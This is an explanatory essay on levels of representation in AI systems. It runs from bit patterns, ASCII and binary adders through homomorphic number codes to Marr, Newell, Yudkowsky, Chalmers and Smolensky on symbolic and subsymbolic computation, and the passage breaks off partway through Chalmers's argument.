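# Levels of representation in AI systems, from bit patterns to concepts

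## What a representation is, and what a level is

In artificial intelligence and cognitive science, a representation is a state or structure in a system that stands for something and that the system uses on that basis. A bit pattern in a calculator can stand for a number, and a record in a database can stand for a customer. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes the usual strategy for explaining, in terms of representations, how a system manages a task. Researchers find a part of the system that tracks something outside it that is relevant to the task, then work out how operations on that part lead to behaviour that suits the thing it tracks.

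The words "uses on that basis" exclude many cases. The rings in a tree stump correspond to the tree's age, and a forester can count them to date the tree. But as Martínez points out, nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent the age to the forester but not to the tree. Newell (1981) held a similar view of computers in *The Knowledge Level*. In his view, a data structure does nothing by itself, and it represents an object because the procedures that process it transform it in ways that fit that interpretation. To tell whether eight bits represent the number thirteen, one therefore has to look at what the machine does with them.

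### Vehicle, code and referent

The number thirteen can be written on a page as "13", XIII or a row of thirteen strokes. Writers on the subject therefore distinguish the vehicle, the physical or formal item that does the representing, from the referent, the thing it stands for. Only the vehicle has effects. Ink reflects light and a charged memory cell can switch a transistor, while the number thirteen does neither. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* concludes that, in general, a representation causes things only through its vehicle. The philosopher William Ramsey applies this to computers in *Representation in classical computational theories* (2007), where he says that a computer turns numerals into other numerals rather than numbers into sums.

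A code is the rule that assigns a vehicle to each item in a set. Computers build their vehicles from bits, which have two possible states, written 0 and 1. They usually handle bits in groups of eight, called bytes. In ordinary binary notation, each place is worth twice the place to its right. The places in a byte are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 00001101 is 8 + 4 + 1, or thirteen. Eight places allow 256 patterns, enough for the whole numbers from 0 to 255.

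Text uses a different code. Cerf (1969), in *ASCII format for Network Interchange*, proposed that the computers on an early network exchange characters in ASCII, a standard table that gives each character seven bits, with a 0 in front to fill out the byte. The character "1" is in column 3, row 1 of the table. The column supplies the bits 011 and the row supplies 0001, so the full byte is 00110001. The character "3" is two rows further down, at 00110011. A file that contains the text "13" therefore holds the two bytes 00110001 00110011, while a program that stores thirteen as a one-byte integer holds 00001101, a pattern that doesn't appear anywhere in the text's two bytes.

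Mixing up the codes gives odd results. Under the integer code, the two text bytes are 49 and 51. An adding circuit that receives them will produce 100, or 01100100, which is the ASCII code for the letter "d". Read as a single sixteen-bit integer, they make 12,595. The integer byte 00001101 can also be mistaken for text, because in ASCII it is the carriage return, a control character that moves the printing position back to the start of the line. Cerf mentions that the computer at UCLA used it to mark the end of a line, while the one at SRI, a research institute in California, used a full stop. Nothing in the byte marks it as a number or as a carriage return, so the program that receives it has to apply one code or the other.

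In binary-coded decimal, another code for numbers, each decimal digit takes four bits. Thirteen is 0001 0011, which in plain binary is nineteen. So the phrase "the bits for thirteen" has no definite meaning until someone names the code.

Codes also differ in how much of the referents' structure carries over to the vehicles. The ASCII standard orders characters by their binary values and gives the digits consecutive values, so "1" sorts before "3". The last four bits of each digit's code are that digit in binary. But a program that sorts numerals as text puts "13" before "9", because it compares them character by character and "1" comes before "9". Numbers from 0 to 255 stored as plain binary bytes sort in numerical order.

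A committee chose the ASCII code, and Cerf's text of the standard prescribes no specific meaning for its printed characters "except that which is understood by the users". Brain states have no such chosen code, and philosophers dispute what ties them to the things they represent, which are usually called their "content". Any account of content has to leave room for error, because a state that could never be wrong would hardly count as a representation. Egan notes that nobody can call a state mistaken without first settling what it is supposed to represent. She treats the vehicles of representation as real physical structures but makes their content depend partly on what the researcher is trying to explain. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, a response to her 2025 book on the subject, Mace and Roskies doubt that the two parts of this view fit together, and their subtitle calls them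 "uneasy bedfellows".

### One computer at four levels

A level of description is one of several ways of describing the same system, each with its own units and rules. Suppose a computer keeps count of the crates in a warehouse. There are thirteen in stock, a lorry brings five more, and the program updates the total.

| Level | Units | Rules | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages | Electrical potentials at points in a circuit | The laws of electricity, given the circuit's layout | A voltage outside the range the design allows |
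| Bits | 0s and 1s in fixed positions | The input-output tables of logic gates | A bit other than the one the gates should produce |
| Integers | Whole numbers | Arithmetic | A wrong sum |
| Subject matter | Crates, deliveries, shelves | How crates come and go, and how the firm counts them | A total that does not match the shelves |

At the level of voltages, transistors switch and each wire settles at a high or a low potential. The designer counts anything in the high range as 1 and anything in the low range as 0, ignoring variation within each range, so the circuit can be described in bits. At the level of bits, the patterns 00001101 and 00000101 enter the adding circuit. In the rightmost column, 1 and 1 give 0 with 1 to carry. The carry makes the next column 1, and the process continues to the left, producing 00010010. At the level of integers, 13 + 5 = 18. At the level of the subject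 matter, the warehouse now has eighteen crates.

Egan uses an adder to show how such descriptions connect. Her diagram maps physical states to numerals, and numerals to numbers. The device counts as an adder if, for example, the physical states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the state that stands for 5. The warehouse example needs one more mapping, from numbers to crates.

The levels differ in more than their amount of detail. In Newell's account, each level of a computer has its own medium, such as voltage, bits or symbolic expressions, and its own components and laws. A programmer can work for years without learning how a logic circuit operates. Each level also has its own standard of correctness, as the table's column of errors shows. A voltage always obeys the laws of electricity, so it can be wrong only by the standard of a design meant to produce bits.

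Suppose the warehouse has 200 crates and another 100 arrive. The sum, 300, needs nine bits, but a simple eight-bit adder keeps only the lowest eight, 00101100, which is 44. Every gate has followed its truth table, so there is no error at the level of bits, but the result is wrong at the level of integers. Or suppose the lorry brought four crates and a clerk typed 5. The voltages, bits and arithmetic are all correct, but the total is one crate too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* traces a distinction of this kind to Alan Turing, who in 1950 separated errors of functioning, in which faulty hardware fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine runs correctly but fails at the task people set it.

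An error at a lower level can also cause errors at higher levels. In the Belgian election of 18 May 2003, the electronic count in Schaerbeek, a municipality of Brussels, was 4,096 votes too high. Because 4,096 is 2^12, the value of the thirteenth binary place from the right, a single bit flipping from 0 to 1 would account for the whole surplus. Technicians blamed a cosmic ray, according to the newspaper Dawn. The ray is a conjecture, but the size of the surplus makes the flipped bit easy to believe. The Collège d'experts, the panel that oversaw the voting systems, reported needing several days of work to establish the origin and extent of the incident in its *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003).

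The fault was found because one party had more preference votes for its candidates than votes for its list, which is impossible under the election rules. A total that is 4,096 too high is still a valid integer, so detecting the error required a rule about voting. Newell had described the general pattern, in which errors at a lower level propagate to higher ones and produce behaviour that cannot be explained in the higher level's own terms.

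The subject matter also differs from the other three levels in that most of it lies outside the machine. Newell remarks that an aeroplane carrying an on-board computer has no description in terms of bits and registers, and the same is true of crates. An engineer could check every voltage, bit and sum in the warehouse computer and still not know whether the shelves hold eighteen crates.

### Symbol tokens and activation vectors

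Two kinds of representation recur throughout the history of AI, and they differ in where their structure lies.

A semantic net is a graph of named nodes joined by labelled links. A net about numbers might have a node THIRTEEN with an "is a" link to PRIME-NUMBER and a "greater than" link to TWELVE, which in turn has a "greater than" link to ELEVEN. A program reasons by following the links and adding new ones. Given a rule that "greater than" carries over from one link to the next, it will connect THIRTEEN directly to ELEVEN by matching the shapes of the symbols. Ramsey gives the standard logical case, in which a machine finds the symbol "P", then finds "P > Q" (here, "if P then Q"), and writes down "Q" without needing to use what P and Q are about.

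THIRTEEN in such a net is a symbol token, an item with an arbitrary shape, a role fixed by rules and links, and no internal structure that the computation uses. The computer stores the name as eight ASCII bytes, one for each letter, but the program reads the letters only to check whether two names are the same. If a programmer changed THIRTEEN to G0025 everywhere, the program would reach the same conclusions, apart from the name. By contrast, changing the last bit of the byte 00001101 to 0 lowers every sum that uses it by one, because the adding circuit works on the parts of the pattern.

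Modern language models, the systems behind chatbots, use activation vectors. An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer of a neural network produces for a given input. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. A language model converts text into vectors in a few steps.

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of common words, word fragments, digits and punctuation. These pieces are also called tokens, but they are different from the symbol tokens of a semantic net. Depending on the tokeniser, "13" may be one piece or two. Each piece has an ID number, which serves as a label. If "13" has ID 5,208, that does not make it one greater than the piece with ID 5,207.

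The model then uses the ID to look up a row in a large table. This row is the token's embedding, the vector the network starts from. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the table had 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The vectors then pass through the layers in order, and each layer combines a token's vector with information from the tokens around it to produce a new vector. The token "13" has the same embedding in "bring 13 crates" and "Friday the 13th", but a few layers later its vectors in the two phrases will differ.

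Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the 768 numbers mean, through small adjustments that improve the model's predictions of text. A single number usually has no meaning that anyone can state. When the vector does carry a meaning, it is typically a distributed representation, in which a pattern across many units, rather than any single unit, carries the meaning.

The computer stores each entry of the vector in binary, often in sixteen bits, and those bits match the entry much as 00001101 matches thirteen. But the entry might be 0.037, and we can't tell from that match whether anything in the network corresponds to thirteen. If something does, it will be at a higher level of description, in the pattern across the whole vector or in how that pattern changes from layer to layer. Researchers have to find it by experiment.

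### Where the match lies

An adding circuit can treat 00001101, the binary form of thirteen, exactly as arithmetic requires. But it has nothing at the concept level, where a system sorts, combines and uses its states as categories such as "five" or "butterfly". It cannot pick out a group of thirteen crates, or connect thirteen crates with thirteen votes. A semantic net has a node for the category, with links to other categories, but nothing under the node's name behaves like a number. In a language model, it is not obvious in advance which level to look at. So the question for any of these systems is at which level its representation matches the referent, and what the system lacks if the match holds only at that level.

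The byte example comes from Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002; in print 2007), which proposes building a general intelligence in five layers. Yudkowsky placed the correspondence at the level where 13 is the structure 00001101, and argued that AI had suffered badly from attempts to build high-level processes without the layers underneath.

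## How a bit pattern can mirror a number

Yudkowsky's claim that the match for 13 lies at the level of 00001101 rests on a notion from algebra, the structure-preserving map, or homomorphism. A code is a structure-preserving map for addition if

code(x + y) = code(x) ⊕ code(y)

where ⊕ is some operation on the vehicles. The left side describes adding two numbers and then writing the answer in the code. The right side describes writing both numbers in the code first and then working only on the vehicles. If both routes always end at the same vehicle, a machine that handles nothing but vehicles can do arithmetic.

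Tally marks are a simple case. The code for a number is a row of that many strokes, and ⊕ means pushing two rows together. Thirteen strokes next to six strokes make nineteen, whether or not anyone knew the sum beforehand.

On its own, though, the equation is easy to satisfy. Any code that gives each number its own vehicle, even a list of random names, satisfies it if ⊕ is defined as "find the numbers these names stand for, add them, and give the name of the sum". Tally marks do better because pushing rows together is a physical operation that needs no list of sums. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) states the same equation for arithmetic operations in general. Its codes are designed for neural networks, so it also requires that a network be able to learn the operation on the vehicles.

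### Adding by columns

A binary adder applies the same rule in every column. It takes the two bits in the column and the carry from the column to its right. It writes 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. It carries 1 to the left if at least two of them are 1. For 13 + 6, the inputs are 00001101 and 00000110.

| Column | Bit from 13 | Bit from 6 | Carry in | Bit written | Carry out |
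|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 32, 64 and 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the highest column on the left, the written bits are 00010011, which is 16 + 2 + 1, or nineteen.

In every column, the rule guarantees that a + b + c = s + 2d, where a and b are the two bits, c is the carry in, s is the written bit and d is the carry out. A carry out of the fours column is worth two fours, and it enters the eights column as one eight, which is the same amount. So when we multiply each column's equation by the column's value and add the equations together, every carry appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves the sum of the two inputs equal to the number that the written bits represent. The single-column rule therefore gives correct sums for numbers of any length.

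A real adder has a last column and drops any carry out of it, which is why the eight-bit adder in the warehouse turned 200 + 100 into 44. We can make the equation hold for such sums by letting the code give 44, 300 and 556 the same byte, but then that byte no longer stands for just one number.

### The lookup-table argument

Yudkowsky compares the adder with a design that has only names. He imagines a research team that doesn't know how a processor adds and tries to build an arithmetic "expert system", a program that reasons from facts its programmers entered.

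His argument starts with the tokens, which are opaque to such a program. TWENTY-ONE and SIXTEEN have no parts that could interact to produce THIRTY-SEVEN, so someone has to supply that sum and every other one. A 32-bit number can take 2^32 values, so there are 2^64 pairs to cover, or about eighteen billion billion. At four bytes per answer, the table would fill some 74 billion gigabytes. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would need more than 580 years to complete it. The team could leave out nearly half the entries because x + y = y + x, but the rest would still take centuries.

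An adder doesn't need the table because the numbers it handles have parts that interact under local rules. Each column has three inputs, each 0 or 1, which gives eight possible cases, and a 32-bit adder applies the same eight cases 32 times. This is why Yudkowsky places the match at the level of bits.

He then extends the conclusion to AI in general. Programs that reasoned about everyday life seemed to need an endless supply of stored facts, a difficulty known as the common-sense problem. He thinks many cases of it arose because designers had tried to store descriptions of behaviour that a lower level would have generated.

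Yudkowsky retold the story in a 2007 essay, *Artificial Addition*, set in a world where people can add but have no idea how they do it. Experts have typed tables of sums into pocket calculators, covering all 10,201 pairs of numbers from zero to one hundred. The calculators return an out-of-range error for two hundred plus two hundred. Commentators propose having a machine learn the relations between numbers by observing apples, having it gather sums from the Web, or waiting for more computing power. These proposals would all give the calculators more stored sums, but the calculators still couldn't work out a sum.

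### Routes and running totals

Yudkowsky's parallel case is mental imagery. A program that reasons about journeys by deducing new statements from stored ones needs to be told that a traveller who has followed a route to some point has been at every earlier point on it. It also needs to be told that going from A to B and then from B to C takes one from A to C, and that if X passes Y on the way to B, X is then nearer to B. The list has no obvious end. Yudkowsky thinks people picture the movement and read these facts off the picture, rather than storing them as statements.

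A toy program shows how this could work. A row of twenty squares stands for a road from A to B. Marker X starts on square 3 and moves one square every clock tick. Marker Y starts on square 6 and moves one square every second tick. After eight ticks, X is on square 11 and Y is on square 10. The program can read off that X is nearer to B, that X caught up with Y on square 8, and that X has been on every square from 3 to 11.

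Those facts follow from the rule that a marker can step only to the next square. No programmer entered them. If markers could jump, the statement about earlier points would no longer be true. The squares are useful because the markers have the same limits as travellers, who can't skip a stretch of road.

Animals appear to do something similar. Gallistel (2008), in *Learning and Representation*, describes dead reckoning, in which the brain takes in signals about the animal's speed and direction and adds each new displacement to the sum of the earlier ones. The running total parallels the animal's movement, and the animal uses it to set a course for home. Gallistel calls this a "functioning homomorphism" because the system uses the parallel to act in the world. The total must not decay over time, or the brain would represent a motionless animal as getting closer to home. Gallistel bases much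 of this on behaviour, and wrote that the physical form of such stored values in the nervous system was unknown.

This kind of structure is also easy to update. *The Formats of Cognitive Representation* (Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo) discusses female baboons, which keep track of a ranking of families and of ranks within each family. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has suggested that the baboons represent these rankings in something like a tree diagram. If a family of five rises above a family of six, thirty relations between individuals change. Recording this would take thirty corrections in a list of sentences, but only one moved branch in a tree.

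Yudkowsky describes the low-level elements of imagery as metaphorical "pixels", but they need not form a picture. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo point to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Which cells tend to become active together corresponds to the layout of the spots, but the cells' positions in the brain do not. Researchers have long disputed whether human imagery is picture-like in any sense, and some theories allow only one, language-like format for everything in the mind. The toy program shows that a simulation can replace a list of stored facts, but it doesn't show that people use simulations.

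### Testing the argument

The lookup table also satisfies the equation, with ⊕ as lookup. So the table does match arithmetic at the level of whole tokens, and Yudkowsky comes close to granting this. He calls his own analogy partly unfair because the regularities in a table of sums are real, and even a Martian who read the program without any hint of its purpose could work out that it was about addition.

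The Martian could work out which number each token stands for, even if someone had replaced every name with a random one. Only the token for zero leaves every other token unchanged when added to it. Among the remaining tokens, only the token for one is never the sum of two of them. Adding that token to itself gives the token for two, adding it again gives the token for three, and so on. Yudkowsky thinks a semantic net about everyday things can't be decoded this way, since after a random renaming nobody could tell whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair".

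Someone has to put the match into the whole-number table entry by entry, and it holds only for the entries included. The adder also uses a table, since its column rule is a table with eight rows, just as a child who adds in decimal relies on memorised sums of single digits. But the adder needs far fewer entries because it applies its table to parts of numbers instead of whole numbers.

This makes Yudkowsky's phrase about levels slightly misleading. The equation has numbers on one side and bit patterns on the other, so the match is between two levels, not within either one. The mechanism that keeps the equation true, however, is at the level of bits.

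His two examples also differ. In the row of squares, each square stands for a stretch of road, so parts of the representation stand for parts of what it represents. Tally marks are similar, because one can pair thirteen strokes with thirteen crates. The byte 00001101 mirrors how thirteen behaves in arithmetic rather than a collection of thirteen things. It has eight bits, three of which are 1s, so its bits cannot be paired one-to-one with the crates. The 1 in the fours place reflects how thirteen breaks down into powers of two and does not correspond to any particular crates.

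Yudkowsky also concedes that even if the imaginary team would fail for the reason he gives, that doesn't prove that real AI researchers failed for the same reason. Language models have since provided some evidence on this question. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a reply to the essay, points out that the essay had mocked the approach that produced these models, which was to absorb relations between concepts from huge amounts of text. A commenter objected that a language model able to do arithmetic doesn't explain arithmetic.

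The reply undermines the idea that builders must understand a mechanism before they can produce a system that has it. But it doesn't refute the argument about tokens, because a trained network isn't limited to tokens without parts. Training can give it number representations that have internal structure.

Another objection is that the binary code is only a convention. An engineer could read every high voltage as 0 and every low one as 1. The circuit that took 13 and 6 to 19 would then take 242 and 249 to 236. The true sum is 491, which an eight-bit adder should reduce to 235, so under the new reading the same circuit is always one too high. Whether the circuit matches arithmetic therefore depends on both the code and the operation. Some philosophers argue further that such mappings are too easy to find to explain anything.

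However, the vision scientist David Marr observed in *Vision* (1982) that the properties of addition, such as the fact that 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3, hold in every notation. Notation does affect which facts are easy to find. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary whether it is a power of two. Roman numerals make multiplication very hard. In Marr's terms, each system makes some information explicit and pushes the rest into the background.

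### What each code preserves

The table below gives a few numbers in three codes. The angles come from a sine-and-cosine code, explained further on.

| Number | Binary | Gray code | Angle on a clock with period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0101 | 0111 | 18.0° |
| 6 | 0110 | 0101 | 21.6° |
| 7 | 0111 | 0100 | 25.2° |
| 8 | 1000 | 1100 | 28.8° |
| 13 | 1101 | 1011 | 46.8° |

Binary patterns preserve addition, but they often don't reflect how close two numbers are. Seven and eight are neighbours, yet their patterns differ in all four bits, while those of 13 and 5 differ in only one. This matters when something other than an adder uses the patterns. Kreitner and colleagues, who trained networks to produce numbers in binary, give the example of a network that should answer 7. If training penalises each wrong bit equally, it penalises the answer 8 more than the answer 3, although 8 is much closer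 to 7.

Gray code, named after the Bell Labs researcher Frank Gray, solves part of this problem. Each of its bits is 1 if the corresponding binary bit differs from the bit to its left, so neighbouring numbers always differ in exactly one bit. Engineers use it in sensors that report the position of a rotating shaft. With ordinary binary, a shaft that moves from position 3 (011) to position 4 (100) changes three switches. If they don't all change at the same moment, the sensor may briefly report a wrong position, such as 1 (001) or 5 (101). With Gray code only one switch changes, so the sensor reports either the old position or the new one.

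Gray code always gives neighbouring numbers similar patterns, but it can also give similar patterns to numbers that are far apart. In four-bit Gray code, for example, zero is 0000 and fifteen is 1000, which differ by only one bit.

The drawback of Gray code is that addition is harder. If we feed the Gray patterns for 13 and 6, which are 1011 and 0101, to an ordinary binary adder, it produces 10000, which is the Gray pattern for 31, not 19. The column rule fails because a 1 in a given place no longer has a fixed value; its contribution depends on the bits to its left. In ordinary binary, the last bit shows whether a number is odd or even, but in Gray code we have to count all the 1s. *The Gray Code* (Doran, 2007) includes methods for adding Gray code words, but a circuit that does this is more complex than a binary adder.

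A sine-and-cosine code, or sinusoidal code, places each number on the rim of a clock. Suppose the hand goes round once for every increase of 100. The number x then has the angle, or phase, θ = 360° × x/100, and its code is the position of the hand's tip, (cos θ, sin θ). Close numbers have close positions, at least within half a turn. The numbers 7 and 8 are 3.6° apart, and 13 and 5 are 28.8° apart.

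Because the angle is proportional to the number, adding numbers adds angles. Thirteen is at 46.8° and six at 21.6°, and the total, 68.4°, is where nineteen belongs. A machine that has only the pairs can find the new position from two standard formulas:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Mathematicians combine each pair into a single complex number, cos θ + i sin θ, where i is the square root of −1. By Euler's formula this equals e^(iθ), and the two formulas become one:

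e^(i(α + β)) = e^(iα) × e^(iβ)

So code(x + y) = code(x) × code(y). The operation ⊕ is now multiplication, and the phases add.

One clock with a period of 100 can't distinguish 13 from 113, so a practical code uses several clocks with periods such as 10, 100 and 1,000. Kreitner and colleagues prove that the rule holds on each clock separately, so addition needs no carries. On the clock with period 10, for example, 8 is at 288° and 5 is at 180°. These angles add up to 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the position of 3. The extra ten doesn't have to be carried to the clock with period 100, because that clock's hand has already moved by the full amount of both numbers.

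Multiplying numbers is another matter. To get from x to xy, one has to multiply the angle of x by y, which means raising its code to a power:

code(xy) = code(x)^y

The exponent here is y itself, but the machine has only the code for y, so it must first recover y from its clocks. Multiplication also magnifies small errors. If a hand is off by half a unit, a sum is off by half a unit, but a product with 60 is off by 30. Kreitner and colleagues prove that when each component has finite precision, any correct method has to decode the numbers, do the equivalent of long multiplication, and encode the result again.

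Encoding the logarithm of each number instead gives a simple rule for products, since log(xy) = log x + log y. Slide rules use the same fact, with lengths in place of angles. But addition no longer has a simple rule under this encoding. Kreitner and colleagues tried and failed to build a system that would hold both codes and choose between them.

Plain binary is less elegant than either of these but handles both operations. Since 6 is 4 + 2, a machine can multiply 13 by 6 by shifting 00001101 left two places to get 52, shifting the original pattern left one place to get 26, and adding the results to get 78.

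### An adder without a concept, a name without a mechanism

A code that supports arithmetic well still doesn't provide a concept. Yudkowsky says the same of vision. The visual cortex processes edges, shading and motion in ways that fit the environment, but it "does not know about butterflies". On his account, a concept is a pattern that a mind abstracts from many experiences and can then use both to recognise things and to imagine them. For example, someone with the concept "red" can recognise red things and imagine red grass.

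On this model, a system with a concept of thirteen could recognise that an unfamiliar group has thirteen things and imagine a row of ten crates extended to thirteen, but an adder does neither.

The reverse case is a name without a mechanism. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave programs and data structures names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and so assumed what they had to show. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase that Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) revives. His remedy, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes it, was to call the program's main loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone still found it convincing.

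The node THIRTEEN does badly on this test. If it were renamed, nothing about it would suggest a number that gives nineteen when added to six. An adding circuit passes as an adder under any name, because anyone can feed it 13 and 6 and check the output. The same circuit would fail the test if its designer had labelled it NUMBER-CONCEPT. Mitchell finds the same habit among AI researchers, who name benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure. These names have led to headlines saying that computers read better than people.

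A match with arithmetic can occur without a place in a system of categories, and vice versa, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A programmer could combine them by attaching the byte 00001101 to the node THIRTEEN and sending it to an adder whenever the program needs a sum. The program would then add correctly and could also deduce that thirteen is a prime greater than eleven, but it would still have no way to distinguish thirteen crates from twelve.

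## Levels of description, and where meaning enters

Writers on AI use the word "level" in two senses. The first is a way of describing a process. For example, the same event in the warehouse computer was both a change of voltages and an addition of integers. The best-known levels in cognitive science are of this kind. The second is a layer of machinery that the layers above it depend on to work, and Yudkowsky's five layers are levels in this sense.

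### One process, several descriptions

In *Vision*, Marr argued that a full explanation of an information-processing machine has three parts. The first states what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second describes how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that turns one into the other. The third explains how the physical parts carry out the algorithm.

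David Marr's example was a cash register. It adds prices because of how people expect shopping to work. Someone who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets all these conditions, whereas multiplication would not, because one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. The algorithm might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or it might work in binary. The hardware might consist of toothed wheels or transistors.

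All three explanations are about the same till. Replacing the wheels with transistors can leave the algorithm unchanged, and a till that switches from decimal to binary still adds.

Newell's levels are also descriptions of a single system. The highest level that programmers usually use is the symbol level, which consists of programs and data structures. In *The Knowledge Level*, he proposed the knowledge level above it. There, an observer describes a system only by its goals, available actions and knowledge, and predicts its behaviour with one law: if the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

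Suppose the warehouse program has the goal of keeping at least twenty crates in stock and knows that there are eighteen. We can use the law to predict that it will order more, without knowing whether the total is in binary or decimal. But the law has gaps, as Newell acknowledged. If two suppliers would do equally well, we can't use it to predict which one the program will choose, and we have to look at the symbol level.

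### Layers that depend on one another

Yudkowsky compares his layers to those of the body, which run from atoms through proteins, cells and organs to the whole organism. The right-hand column below applies his layers to an imaginary warehouse robot.

| Layer | What it holds | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Procedures and data structures | Routines that store the camera's pixel values |
| Sensory modalities | Detectors for edges, shading, motion and similar features | Finding the outline of each crate |
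| Concepts | Reusable patterns in long-term storage | "Crate", "thirteen" |
| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | "Thirteen crates with five taken away" |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that serve a goal | Working out whether to reorder before Friday |

The content of the middle three layers usually has different sources. Programmers can build in the modalities, much as genes do for people, but the system should learn its concepts from experience and invent its thoughts as it needs them. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the higher layers to appear automatically once the lower ones exist. Each needs some design of its own, and he warns that five layers of the wrong kind would achieve nothing.

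A till adds whether or not anyone has written down Marr's first explanation, but a robot without Yudkowsky's second layer would have nothing from which to abstract the concept of a crate. The two schemes are compatible, and an engineer could give all three of Marr's explanations for a single one of Yudkowsky's layers, such as the edge detectors.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a triangular light bulb to show what the concept layer has to do. When he tried to picture one, he saw a pyramid with smoothed edges. Forming this image required picking out shape, rather than colour or line width, as the relevant part of "triangular", turning a flat figure into a solid one, and rounding the edges because sharp glass cuts. Putting a token TRIANGULAR next to a token LIGHTBULB does none of this. He calls whatever a concept is made of "symbolstuff". It lets the concept recognise things through the feature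 detectors and, in reverse, produce images through them.

He offers the light bulb as an illustration, not as evidence, since people can't observe most of what happens when they imagine something. His order of layers has also become harder to defend. Language models trained on text alone have no built-in sensory modality, yet they can describe a triangular light bulb and discuss its sharp edges. This shows that a system can combine concepts in useful ways without the second layer as he described it, though it doesn't show that the models picture the bulb.

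### Units of computation and units of meaning

Yudkowsky places himself in a tradition that asks what symbols are made of, and cites Hofstadter and Chalmers as part of it. *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers, 1992) gives the most exact version of the idea. It starts from two meanings of the word "symbol", which can refer to a computational token, one of the smallest items that a computation operates on, or to a representation, an item that stands for something.

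In classical AI, the smallest items a program handles are also the smallest items that have meanings. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed in 1976 that a physical system that manipulates symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Their symbols stand for things and have no parts that matter to the computation. The programming language LISP calls such items atoms. For example, a LISP program might describe a circus with an expression that contains the atoms ELEPHANT and CLYDE.

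A neural network with distributed representations computes over individual units and connections, but its representations are patterns of activity across many units. Chalmers therefore defines a symbolic system as one in which the level of computation coincides with the level of representation, and a subsymbolic system as one in which computation takes place at a lower level than representation.

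Under this definition, whether a system is symbolic doesn't depend on its hardware or programming language. A network that uses one unit for each concept is symbolic, because its units both compute and represent. A LISP program that simulates a distributed network is subsymbolic, because its LISP atoms stand for activation values and connection strengths, not for concepts such as elephants.

Chalmers argues that storing symbols such as ELEPHANT as patterns of bits doesn't make every program subsymbolic, because those bits only ever act together as an arbitrary label, like the letters of THIRTEEN in the semantic net. In a distributed pattern, each unit has its own effect on what happens next. He also argues that a system isn't subsymbolic if we can redescribe the whole process as symbolic computation at a higher level, because the lower level is then only a detail of how the machine works.

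Chalmers's two tests usually give the same result, but they differ for the eight-bit adder. Its bits have separate effects, unlike those of ELEPHANT, and only the whole byte represents thirteen. But the adder fails the further condition, because "add, and subtract 256 if the result exceeds 255" describes it completely at the level of whole numbers.

The further condition comes from *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), the main statement of the subsymbolic view. Connectionism studies the mind through models made of networks of simple units. Smolensky distinguishes the conceptual level, whose items correspond to the concepts people consciously use, from a subconceptual level between it and the level of neurons. He proposes that intuitive skills, such as speaking one's native language, can be described completely, formally and precisely only at the subconceptual level.

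His example is a network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to turn English verbs into their past tenses. At the conceptual level, it turns "go" into "went". Inside the network, "go" is a large pattern over units for fine details of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Each unit has a meaning of its own, different from that of the whole pattern, although Chalmers describes the units of distributed networks as carrying no meaning individually. Meaning therefore enters this network below the level of words.

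In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, John McCarthy (1987), the computer scientist who designed LISP, was perhaps surprisingly receptive to the idea of a level between symbols and neurons. He found it plausible enough to explore, and thought Smolensky's conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient was even more worth exploring.

### Hofstadter's active symbols

Hofstadter's 1982 report *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation* had made a similar case some years earlier. He thought that formal tokens such as "hamburger" had no meaning, and that making them obey rules would not give them any. In his view, the brain's symbols are large-scale patterns of neural activity, in which teams of firings trigger other teams, as groups of ants do in a colony. He called them active symbols because they affect one another directly, without a central program to manipulate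 them.

Hofstadter then tried to build a program on this principle. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984) describes a plan for a system that would find analogies through the interaction of "codelets", small pieces of code that run in a partly random order. A typical puzzle is "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" One codelet might detect that j follows i in the alphabet, and another might mark some letters as a possible group. No codelet contains the answer, which is usually ijl. Hofstadter and Mitchell, who developed the program together, describe its overall behaviour as a statistical consequence of many small actions.

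Copycat is only a partial test of Hofstadter's claim, though, because its designers hand-coded its network of concepts, such as "successor" and "last". The small actions determine how active each concept becomes and when one can take the place of another, but they did not produce the concepts themselves.

### Does meaning need structure below the symbol?

Chalmers builds his distinction into an argument, as a repair to John Searle's claim that no program can produce understanding by manipulating symbols. It runs roughly as follows:

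1. In a classical program, the token for a concept has no internal structure that the computation uses.
2. Rules for manipulating such tokens can never by themselves give those tokens meaning.
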